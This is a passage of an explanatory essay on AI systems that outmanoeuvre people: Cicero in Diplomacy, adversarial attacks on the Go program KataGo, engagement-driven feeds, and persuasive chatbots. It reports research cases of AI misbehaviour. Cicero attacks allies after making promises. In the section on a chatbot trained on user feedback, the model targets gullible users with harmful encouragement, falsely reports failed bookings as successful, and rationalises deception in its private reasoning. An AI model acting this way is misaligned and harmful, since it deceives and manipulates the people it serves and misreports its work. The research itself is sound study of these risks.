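6. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would damage Cicero's position.

To teach the language model to write such messages, the researchers had to attach an intent to each human message in the training data. Players lie and change their minds, so the researchers couldn't use the moves players later made. Instead, they trained another model to predict moves from conversations in which the players seemed to be telling the truth. For every message, this model estimated what the two players would do if the conversation ended there. Experts judged Cicero's unfiltered messages in 126 situations and found 93% consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a model given the position but no intent.

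In one example, Cicero plays France and has proposed a truce to England. If England agrees and asks France to pull back its fleet, Cicero predicts with 85% probability that England will retreat, and pulls back its own fleet. If England refuses, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and keeps its armies on the coast. If England agrees but asks France to leave two valuable positions undefended, Cicero moves its fleet away but keeps its armies where they are. Cicero takes into account what players usually do after such a message and whether England would profit from doing something else, but it never estimates whether England is lying.

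Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who had not been told they were playing a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. These results are good evidence that Cicero played well when each negotiation lasted five minutes. The researchers suspect that the time pressure helped its occasional strange messages pass as human mistakes.

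Whether Cicero deceived its allies is disputed. Bakhtin and colleagues describe its messages as largely honest and helpful to their recipients, because it wrote them to match the move it was planning. Critics have objected that it still made promises to allies and then attacked them. Both descriptions can be accurate, since Cicero reconsidered its plan after every message. Suppose it truthfully tells England that it plans to stay out of the English Channel. If Germany then offers to support an attack through the Channel, and the attack becomes the best move, Cicero makes it. The planner slightly favors moves that fit the conversation, but it has no rule that Cicero must keep its word or warn England of the change.

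Cicero's filters also removed messages that would hurt its position, such as one that revealed a coming attack, so it could withhold hostile plans. In a test, the filter for contradictions caught only 65% of the messages that conflicted with the plan, so Cicero could send some falsehoods by accident. The design shows little sign of deception if that requires an intention to mislead at the moment of speaking, because the planner isn't designed to produce false messages. But it does allow deception in the broader sense of letting an ally rely on a promise that no longer holds. Under either definition, England's plan fails because England believed something that Cicero had written.

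Cicero modelled players' intentions as moves. It could predict that a player would march on Belgium, and it assumed that everyone wanted a better position on the board. It did not separately model why a person was playing or what she would regard as a betrayal. In the truce example, England's refusal gives a reason, "I can't trust that you won't stab me". The planner used this message as evidence that an attack was likely. It could not represent that a few turns of good behaviour might repair England's distrust, because it modelled only a conversation's effect on the current turn.

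Cicero's language model may have contained more information about reasons than its planner did. In a test game against one of the researchers, Cicero, playing France, tried to get Turkey to give up its claim to Tunis. When Turkey objected that its other targets were impossible to take, Cicero listed the moves that would take them, and Turkey agreed. Cicero persuaded Turkey by giving reasons, but the intent behind its messages contained only moves, and the researchers say that intents gave Cicero little control over when to explain itself. The language model had learned from millions of human messages what players write when they want someone to move elsewhere. The reasons it gave Turkey were also about the board, where the same things count as an advantage for every player.

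Cicero's high scores show that a program can win at five-minute negotiations without planning how its words will affect a relationship. They are weaker evidence about slower games, which Bakhtin and colleagues expect to be harder because people use the extra time for longer and more detailed negotiations.

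## Go programs and the attack that beats them

Go has two players and no alliances, so a program can learn it through self-play without the human conventions that DORA lacked in Diplomacy. Players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all. A group is alive if its owner can always prevent capture, and dead otherwise.

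A good Go player makes plans about groups of stones, such as giving up three in a corner to save twenty in the centre. Go programs defeat such plans without identifying them. They can only choose among legal moves, unlike the imagined program that bribes its opponent, and they look for moves that raise their chance of winning.

### How the search works

KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, uses a neural network with two main outputs. One gives a probability for each possible next move, and the other estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe how such programs use these outputs to build a tree of possible continuations:

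1. The program starts from the current position and follows one line of play through the tree it has built so far.
2. On its own turns, it picks the move with the best score, which combines the chance of winning found so far with a bonus for moves it has hardly explored. On the opponent's turns, it picks the move that looks worst for itself, with a similar bonus.
3. When the line reaches a position that isn't in the tree, the program adds it, and the network estimates the chance of winning from there.
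4. The program updates the averages for every position on the way.
5. After a set number of repetitions, it usually plays the move it has explored most.

The score for a move $c$ on the program's own turn is

$$V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(c)},$$

where $V(c)$ is the average chance of winning found after that move, $\pi(c)$ is the network's probability for it, $n(c)$ is the number of positions already examined after it, $N$ is the total for all moves, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on exploration. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 and the program has examined 100 positions. One move has an average of 60%, a probability of 50% and 60 positions behind it, so it scores 0.68. Another has an average of 55%, a probability of 20% and only 9 positions, so it scores 0.75, and the program explores it next.

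The search assumes that every opponent wants the program to lose. Programmers build this in by reversing a sign in the formula on the opponent's turns. The program guesses which of her replies are worth examining from the probabilities of the moves it would play in her place. If a professional places a stone to prepare an invasion thirty moves later, the program reacts only to the change in its estimates.

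This was enough to beat the best human players. AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee Sedol in 2016. According to TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI*, Lee retired three years later, calling AI "an entity that cannot be defeated." A later program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo is even stronger. Without search, its network plays at about the level of a top-100 European professional.

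### Training an attacker

Wang and colleagues trained another program, the attacker, to beat KataGo. The attacker started with a random network and played against fixed copies of KataGo. It had no access to the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could get the network's move probabilities for any position. In its own search, the attacker chose KataGo's moves according to those probabilities. An untrained program would lose nearly every game against a top opponent, so the researchers began with early versions of KataGo, moved on to later ones as the attacker improved, and then let KataGo search more.

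A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker exploited this by leading KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used in training. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, although it was trained with only 0.13% as much computing. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. This defeated the attacker completely, so they repeated the attacker's training against the changed KataGo.

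The new attacker found a different weakness, which it exploits with what Wang and colleagues call the cyclic attack. In a typical game, it plays poorly from the start and soon has a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds this group with a ring of its own stones. Over the next hundred or so moves, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside and then captures it. KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that someone who had played for only a few months might find, such as capturing the small group inside. But for most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and that estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

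| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human when it examines 4,096 positions per move. Examining ten million takes more than an hour per move, even on a fast home computer. The researchers also took five positions in which KataGo had made its losing move after examining a million positions, and let it examine a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. More search does help, but the attacker learned to make the capture unavoidable earlier. In the attacker's wins against the ten-million-position version, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came about eight moves before it happened, compared with about six for a version that searched much less.

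David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network passes information around the ring without detecting when it returns to a point it has already counted. A ring with five liberties could then look as safe as a group with ten or fifteen. Wang and colleagues found evidence that the closed shape matters. They took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone so that the ring was no longer closed. This didn't change the danger to any group or the best move, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The experiment doesn't show whether double counting is the reason.

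### A weak player with a good forecast

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is bad at Go and loses to ordinary amateurs. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. In a month on an online Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and reached only a beginner's ranking.

The attack on KataGo supports the argument that a machine can win without understanding its opponent. The attacker had an accurate forecast of KataGo's next move and had learned from experience where its own moves would lead. It didn't need to represent the purpose of KataGo's moves or why KataGo evaluated the ring as safe.

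Predicting KataGo's moves more accurately helped the attacker further. By default, the attacker's search treats KataGo as a player that doesn't search. Wang and colleagues found five games in which the attacker had a winning position against KataGo searching a million positions, but made a mistake and lost. When they let the attacker simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions. In one of them, it needed to simulate only ten thousand of the million positions KataGo searched.

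The Go attacker could practise as many times as needed against the same program it would later face, and that program never learned from a defeat. But nobody can practise on a person in this way. Even the adversaries that steered people's choices had to train on an imitation of those people.

It depended heavily on this. Without further training, it won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, another strong program, and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, because it still forecast their moves as if they were KataGo's. It forecast people's moves the same way. Wang and colleagues doubt that forecasting human moves better would have won it many more games, since its tactics often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

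### A person learns the method

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team and a strong amateur player, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the attack himself. He lures the program into surrounding a small group of his stones, then surrounds the program's ring while securing enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring wins him the game. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the same Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero as well, when each examined 100,000 positions per move. In Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, he described the method as "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. Other people have since used it against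 several top programs.

Pelrine had no access to KataGo's move probabilities, and his version of the attack worked much better against other programs than the attacker's did. *Human games*, a page on the researchers' website, records that he won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it examined 4,096 positions per move. The comparison is uneven, because Leela Zero searched more against the attacker and Pelrine plays ordinary Go far better. Still, someone who understands that these programs misjudge rings can build one against any of them, while a program that has learned one opponent's replies may have to train again for another.

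His success also illustrates how understanding and trial and error can work together. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and to analyse games, but apparently nobody had exploited this weakness. According to Engadget, the researchers' program played more than a million games to find it. Pelrine then needed only the program's game records to learn how to exploit it.

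### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that a small share of its games started from positions with the attack under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning against versions of KataGo that searched. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired KataGo, it won 47% of games against a version that examined 4,096 positions per move.

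Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat KataGo again. In the second, they changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board mostly by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might explain its trouble with large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a transformer, a network in which any part of the board can directly influence any other. With a lot of search, this program played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

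| Defended program | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 4,096 | 59% |
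| After nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring with many stones open to capture | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives up two stones, apparently predicting that it can recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The mistake is strange because KataGo trained with that rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. *Adversarial policies in Go*, from the same website, reports that Pelrine learned this attack too.

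The defences made attacks harder, especially when the program searched deeply. After nine rounds, the repaired program lost only a few percent of its games against the attacks it had trained on, but it failed against new variations that a person would hardly notice. The transformer results rule out convolution as the only cause. They also suggest that ordinary training doesn't fix the problem, since the transformer became more vulnerable to the original attack as it grew stronger at Go. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays copies of itself may never see anyone build a ring on purpose, so it can judge rings badly without losing games because of it.

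They suggest training against a more varied set of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while someone attacks it. Other researchers have tried combining the two kinds of network. Tseng and colleagues report that the combined network was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still misjudged some rings.

### Blind spots in programs and people

KataGo's failure supports the view that a machine needs understanding to cope with opponents who adapt. KataGo beats every human who plays ordinary Go, but it loses to a beginner's tactics in positions where an amateur with the concept of a living group would know what to do. However, KataGo seems to lack an understanding of Go itself, and the experiments don't test whether understanding people would help it. It might help, because a person who saw the attacker gradually surrounding the ring could ask what the stones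 were for and become suspicious, whereas KataGo only estimates the position's value. But that person could also save the ring just by counting its liberties correctly.

Defenders of the program can reply that human experts have blind spots too. Strong chess players sometimes overlook a checkmate in one move, and nobody concludes that they don't understand checkmate. Also, nobody has been able to search for a professional's weaknesses by playing a million games against her while she forgets each one. Such a search might find a trick that beats her every time.

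People and KataGo can be compared by how they respond after someone points out the mistake. Tseng and colleagues think the defence would be easy to explain to a novice, and that the variations make little difference to how hard it is for a person. KataGo trained on examples for 17 months and still lost to a larger ring. This suggests that it learned to recognise particular rings without learning what makes a ring safe.

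A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about these attacks, said KataGo might either have nearly the right concepts with one or two bugs, or have endless small errors, so that someone could always train a new attacker. If there were only a few bugs, each new attack should take more computing to find than the last, until nobody could find another. So far the amount of computing hasn't risen steadily. The original ring attack took about 2,200 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), the gift attack about 1,900, and the attack on the May 2024 version about 3,700, counting the earlier training each built on. The attack that leaves many stones open to capture took only about 1,400, though it rarely works against a program that searches deeply.

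Winning more games wouldn't be enough to show that a program has the concept. An early version of KataGo survived some attacks better than later versions, and Wang and colleagues think this was because, like human beginners, it made many unnecessary captures, which happened to save its stones. A better test would use positions where only the right move works, with rings of sizes and shapes that never appeared in training. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) describes a test of this kind for simpler tasks, such as capturing and saving stones. The test separates results on familiar and new shapes and takes the correct answers from the rules of the game.

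Researchers can also look for the concept inside the network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) does this for ladders, long chases across the board that beginners learn to read early. The researchers froze the trained network and trained a small added output to predict whether the chased stones would escape. The output could succeed only if the frozen network already carried information about ladders, and it did much better when the network included transformer layers. The same method could show whether a network tracks the true number of liberties around a ring.

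The comparison also requires testing people against this kind of attack. Researchers could train a network to imitate one professional from her recorded games, train an attacker against that network, and have her play the attacker. If she fell for a trap once and avoided it afterwards, her blind spot would be unlike KataGo's. If she kept losing to slight variations of the trap, in positions that a beginner could save, KataGo's losses would be much weaker evidence that it lacks the concept of a living group.

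## Feeds that learn to hold attention

A social media company can use trial and error on its users at a scale that would be impossible against one professional game player. Its ranking algorithm chooses posts for millions of people every day, records how they respond and adjusts its later choices. A user may plan to read for ten minutes and go to bed, and the algorithm can make that plan fail without representing it.

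Most feeds rank posts by predicting engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that an algorithm built to maximise clicks will do more than find posts people like: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" (quoted in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum). He adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. The algorithm would not need to know that people exist to do this, since a user's mind only has to be the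 part of its environment that turns posts into clicks.

The person who asked the question accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but doubts that existing ones do. Changing people is hard, so the benefit of doing it might be too small to distinguish from noise, or tiny compared with the benefit of showing people what they already like. Introducing someone to a new channel is also different from changing what she wants, even though both make her next clicks easier to predict.

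### Giving up a click to get more later

Suppose a feed shows each user one item today and one tomorrow. Item A is a partisan video, which 40% of users click. Seeing it once gives people a taste for such videos, and 70% of them will click the next one. Item B is a general news clip, which 50% of users click, and seeing it doesn't change their tastes.

| Item shown today | Clicks today per 100 users | Most clicks available tomorrow | Total |
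|---|---|---|---|
| A, the partisan video | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| B, the news clip | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If training scores the feed only on the next click, the feed learns to show B. If training scores it on both days, it learns to show A. Let $\gamma$ be the weight that training gives to tomorrow's click. Showing A pays whenever

$$0.4+0.7\gamma > 0.5+0.5\gamma,$$

which means whenever $\gamma$ is above one half. The adversaries that steered people's choices in the laboratory made the same kind of trade when they gave up points early in a task. The feed could learn it from two averages in a trial, as the subscription program did, provided that someone counts tomorrow's clicks as part of the result of today's choice.

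In this example, the users become keener, but Russell's claim is about predictability. Suppose a woman wants sport on some days and cooking on others, and the feed can't predict which. It gets a click half the time. If she loses interest in cooking and wants only sport, it gets a click every time, although she is no more eager than before. Predictability helps the feed only when it concerns what people will click, since someone who never clicks anything is also perfectly predictable.

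A feed scored on the next click can also change its users by accident. Suppose it shows A at random on 5% of visits to check whether its estimates are still right. After 20 visits, about 64% of users will have seen A at least once and acquired a taste for partisan videos. If the feed adapts to what each user now clicks, it will go on showing them those videos. The feed is only exploiting a change it had no incentive to cause, though an outsider who saw the drift could easily conclude that the feed had caused it on purpose.

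### Where the long view comes from

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how a learner that ignores the future can come to behave as if it cared about the future. The paper calls an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve the system's score, and "hidden" if the system would not learn the behaviour even with unlimited training. In the example above, the incentive to show A is present for both feeds but hidden from the one scored on the next click.

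The test is a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point in the current round and gains a full point in the next. A program that always cooperates scores 0 per round, and one that always defects scores −0.5. If training counts only the current round, the program should defect, and programs trained this way by a simple method did defect in the tests.

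Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained many such programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A program that had been cooperating was still collecting the benefits when selection happened, so it looked better than the others and got copied. With large populations, cooperation often became dominant, although each program still learned only from its current reward.

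Q-learning, another learning method, sometimes had the same result without any outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. The program tended to repeat its last move, so most of its cooperation came in rounds when it was also being rewarded for having cooperated before. It wrongly credited that reward to its current move, which made it act as if it were planning ahead.

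A company can be an outer loop too. Its engineers may train every version of a feed to predict the next click, test the versions on different groups of users, and keep whichever one people use most over a month. This process selects for long-term use even if no program represents that incentive and no engineer knows why the winning version won.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service, in which reading about a topic always increases a reader's interest in it and readers who dislike the top article gradually leave. They scored the recommender on how accurately it predicted clicks. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, as did the rate of change in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. So a feed can also become more accurate by driving away the people it can't predict. The simulation shows that selection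 can speed up these shifts, but it isn't evidence that real readers behave this way, because the shifts were built in. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each program to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another program would get the benefits of its actions. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a recommender trained on long-term engagement with one trained on immediate engagement. The simulated users gradually adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy, and some tastes make their choices less random. The long-term recommender pushed nearly all users towards one of these predictable tastes. The other recommender pushed them the same way, but less.

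| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the same items by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Trained on long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender earned 31% more engagement than the short-term one by recommending items that would have been worth nothing to the same users before they used it. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Russell co-wrote the paper, which is more cautious than his book. It states that nobody has yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice, and that the researchers chose a setting in which the long-term system would act on its incentive to do so.

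Companies have reasons unrelated to manipulation for adopting long-term scoring. Clickbait gets clicks but annoys people, so a feed scored on whether they come back next week should show less of it. Carroll and colleagues report growing interest in training recommenders by reinforcement learning, and they list YouTube and Meta among the companies leading the work. According to the forum page, a Facebook experiment used the method to decide which notifications to send. But an algorithm that can learn that clickbait drives people away can also learn which posts make them use the feed more.

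### What happens to people on real feeds

Critics often treat three claims about feeds as one: that they frustrate people's own plans for their time, that they change people's opinions, and that they change people to make them easier to predict. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

Milli and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on whether feeds give people what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Users rated the tweets in random order without knowing which list each came from. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users said they wanted to see the algorithm's tweets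 slightly more overall (by 0.06), but its political tweets less (by 0.18).

Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with the latest tweets. So the algorithm holds attention partly with political posts that people say they would rather not see. This doesn't show that it defeats their plans, because someone can dislike a post and still spend exactly as long on Twitter as she meant to. Nobody in the study said how long they meant to spend there.

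*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on X, formerly Twitter, that randomly assigned users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, about 23% of the people who stayed on it cut down their use of X, compared with 18% of those who were switched to the algorithmic feed. The difference may include some people who wanted to cut down and failed, and others who enjoyed the algorithmic feed more.

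*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests asking people how much time they would want to spend on a platform next month. A researcher could ask this, then assign the feeds at random. If people who wanted to spend ten hours spent eleven on one feed and fifteen on the other, that would be good evidence that the second feed frustrates their plans. Without a test like this, the claim about time is plausible but only indirectly supported.

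Studies of whether feeds change people's opinions have found different results on different platforms. In an experiment published in 2023, academics working with Meta replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed for some users during the 2020 American election. Gauthier and colleagues recount that this changed the political content those users saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Milli and colleagues point out that the experiment could not capture a slower effect, in which people learn what a ranking algorithm promotes and change what they write. Switching some users to a chronological feed does not change what everyone else has learned to post.

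Gauthier and colleagues found another way in which such an experiment can miss an effect. Of their 4,965 participants, about three quarters had been using X's algorithmic feed beforehand. Switching them to the chronological feed had no significant effect on their political views. But switching people the other way did:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and immigration.
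- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president.

The accounts people follow seem to explain this. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users started following those activists and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. Turning off the algorithm for someone who has used it for years therefore leaves much of its influence in place. This could explain the results on Facebook and Instagram, although the platforms also differ in other ways. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed are an unusual minority, and they may respond to an algorithm differently from those who never left it.

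Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change in either direction. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that views on current issues shift more easily than political identities, which may take more than a few weeks to change.

Hostility did change in an experiment that made a more targeted change to the feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that reordered their feeds during the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or partisan hostility. After three days with the feed unchanged, the extension spent a week moving these posts far down the feed for some people and adding more of them for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of the posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and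 people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Each result only just reached statistical significance, but they point in opposite directions, as they should if the posts were responsible. The study appeared in 2024 as *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* and in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

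So there is good evidence that the ranking of posts on X can slightly change people's opinions and feelings, but the Meta experiment provided no evidence that ranking did so on Facebook or Instagram.

For Russell's claim to hold, the change would also have to earn the feed more clicks, and the algorithm would have to have learned to cause it for that reason. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they reposted or liked what they saw. If making people more hostile doesn't increase engagement, maximising engagement wouldn't in itself lead a feed to do it. But a week may be too short to tell, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger study might find a small effect. They also found that people engage more with political posts than with others, which would lead a feed to promote politics even if it were optimised only for the next click.

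In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, engagement rose when people switched to the algorithm. But the algorithm may have picked more engaging posts without changing people's tastes. To test whether a feed changes tastes, researchers could give two groups different feeds for some months, then give both the same feed and compare how predictably they click. They would also have to find posts like item A, which the algorithm promotes even though they earn fewer clicks today. Outsiders can't look for such posts properly without access to the ranking model. Twitter has published some of its code but, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues noted in 2023, not the trained numbers inside its models. The claim that feeds change people in order to predict them therefore rests on a sound argument and simulations, without direct evidence from a real feed.

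### A chatbot that learned whom to encourage

Language models can also learn from their users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down after a reply. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this could lead to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to write more replies like those with high ratings and fewer like those with low ones.

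In one setting, simulated users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. Each conversation began with a description of the user, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

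Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour and to give the rest appropriate advice. The incentive was small, because telling the two groups apart would please only 2 more users in 100 than advising everyone sensibly. The effect also appeared when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility and differed in other ways, so it didn't depend on the word "gullible".

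The model learned different tactics in other settings. When a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the trip was a good idea. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, the model learned to leave out the dangers, because the simulated users enjoyed the experience and gave better ratings afterwards.

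These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the model didn't need a long-term incentive. A feed that changes a user to get more clicks gets them only later, but a chatbot scored on approval can raise its score by exploiting someone's weakness within the same conversation. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm, which they attributed to unstable training.

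Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little, even when it made up 75% of the total. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task it replaced the lies with subtler attempts to talk people out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users, which makes sense because such tests rarely include the few users that model treats differently.

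The main weakness is that no real person took part. The researchers decided that some users would reward harmful encouragement, so the experiment doesn't measure how many people do. It does show that the model would learn to pick out such people even if they were rare. As for understanding, the model needed only a rule for telling the two groups of users apart by some cue and replying differently to each. But it had already learned from human writing what gullibility is and how people encourage each other, which may be why it found the rule within a few rounds of training.

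### Does manipulation require intent?

Many definitions of manipulation require intent, so they may not cover this chatbot, though it seems natural to say that it manipulated its users. Carroll, Chan and colleagues organise the existing definitions around four elements: an incentive to influence someone, an intent to do so, covertness (the person doesn't realise how the system is trying to influence her) and harm.

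An incentive to manipulate doesn't show that manipulation has occurred, because a system may never learn to act on it. An incentive isn't necessary either, since a program that acts at random could happen to do something manipulative. This is one reason to include intent in the definition of manipulation. Otherwise, a single accidental message from a program that is still trying things out could count. But nobody agrees on what intent would be in a machine or how to detect it.

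Carroll, Chan and colleagues propose that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They also discuss more exact definitions. Under one by Ashton, who is among the authors, a system intends a result if:

1. it could have acted differently,
2. it can observe whether the result occurs,
3. it foresees that its action will cause the result, and
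4. the result benefits it.

By Ashton's definition, the feed that shows item A arguably intends the clicks it gets, because it could have shown B, it can observe clicks, and its stored score for A may serve as a forecast of them. But it doesn't observe the user's new taste for partisan videos, and it forecasts only the clicks that follow, not the taste itself. So the feed would intend to get 110 clicks without intending to change anyone.

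Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that a system intended an action it performed if it had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them, according to the system's own model of the world and its own measure of value. This definition is hard to apply to a feed that has learned only which item to show, because the feed may have no model of the world.

Kenton and colleagues use a behavioural test instead, counting something as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. If partisan videos stopped giving people a taste for more, a feed that was still learning would soon go back to showing B. A copy that no longer learned would keep showing A and fail the test, even though it treated users exactly as it did before. By this standard, whatever resembles intent belongs more to the training process than to the program people use.

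Williams and colleagues asked their trained chatbot to write out its reasoning in private before replying, which might reveal its intent. It almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, and often showed a willingness to deceive her for her own benefit. It rarely gave an openly harmful motive. If the reasoning is accurate, the model intended to manipulate people and believed it was helping. But earlier research has found that such written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. The researchers suspect that the model had learned the excuses it gave to users and was reusing them in its private reasoning.

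Some philosophers set a lower standard. Carroll, Chan and colleagues report Baron's view that a human manipulator need only intend some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. A company could meet that standard by rewarding a feed for monthly use and never checking how the feed obtains it, even if the algorithm has no intentions. In law, manipulating a financial market is an offence in the United States only if it is intentional, but British law does not require intent. A rule like the American one would be hard to enforce against a feed that had learned to show item A, unless someone at the company knew why showing it worked.

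## Chatbots that persuade

The chatbot that learned whom to encourage practised only on simulated users. Other researchers have tested whether language models can change the minds of real people, which is another way to make a plan fail. A voter who means to oppose a tax, for example, won't do so if a chatbot has persuaded her to support it. People hold political opinions for different reasons, so a persuader who knew a person's reasons would seem to have a great advantage. If language models succeed because they have such knowledge, their success is evidence that a machine has to understand people to defeat their plans, but they might also succeed by other means.

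### Facts, training and personal details

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the model tried to raise the rating. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants' final ratings were on average 9.4 points higher than those of people who had no such conversation. Among those who talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

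The researchers varied several things to find out what made a model persuasive.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a program that predicts persuasion, for open models | 2.32 |
| The same program, for models that companies had already trained extensively | 0.63 |
| Training the model to copy successful conversations | 0.26, not significant |
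| Ten times as much computing in the model's basic training | 1.59 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

The program that chose replies had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program picked the one it predicted would move the person's opinion furthest. The adversaries that steered people's choices in the laboratory relied on similar predictions.

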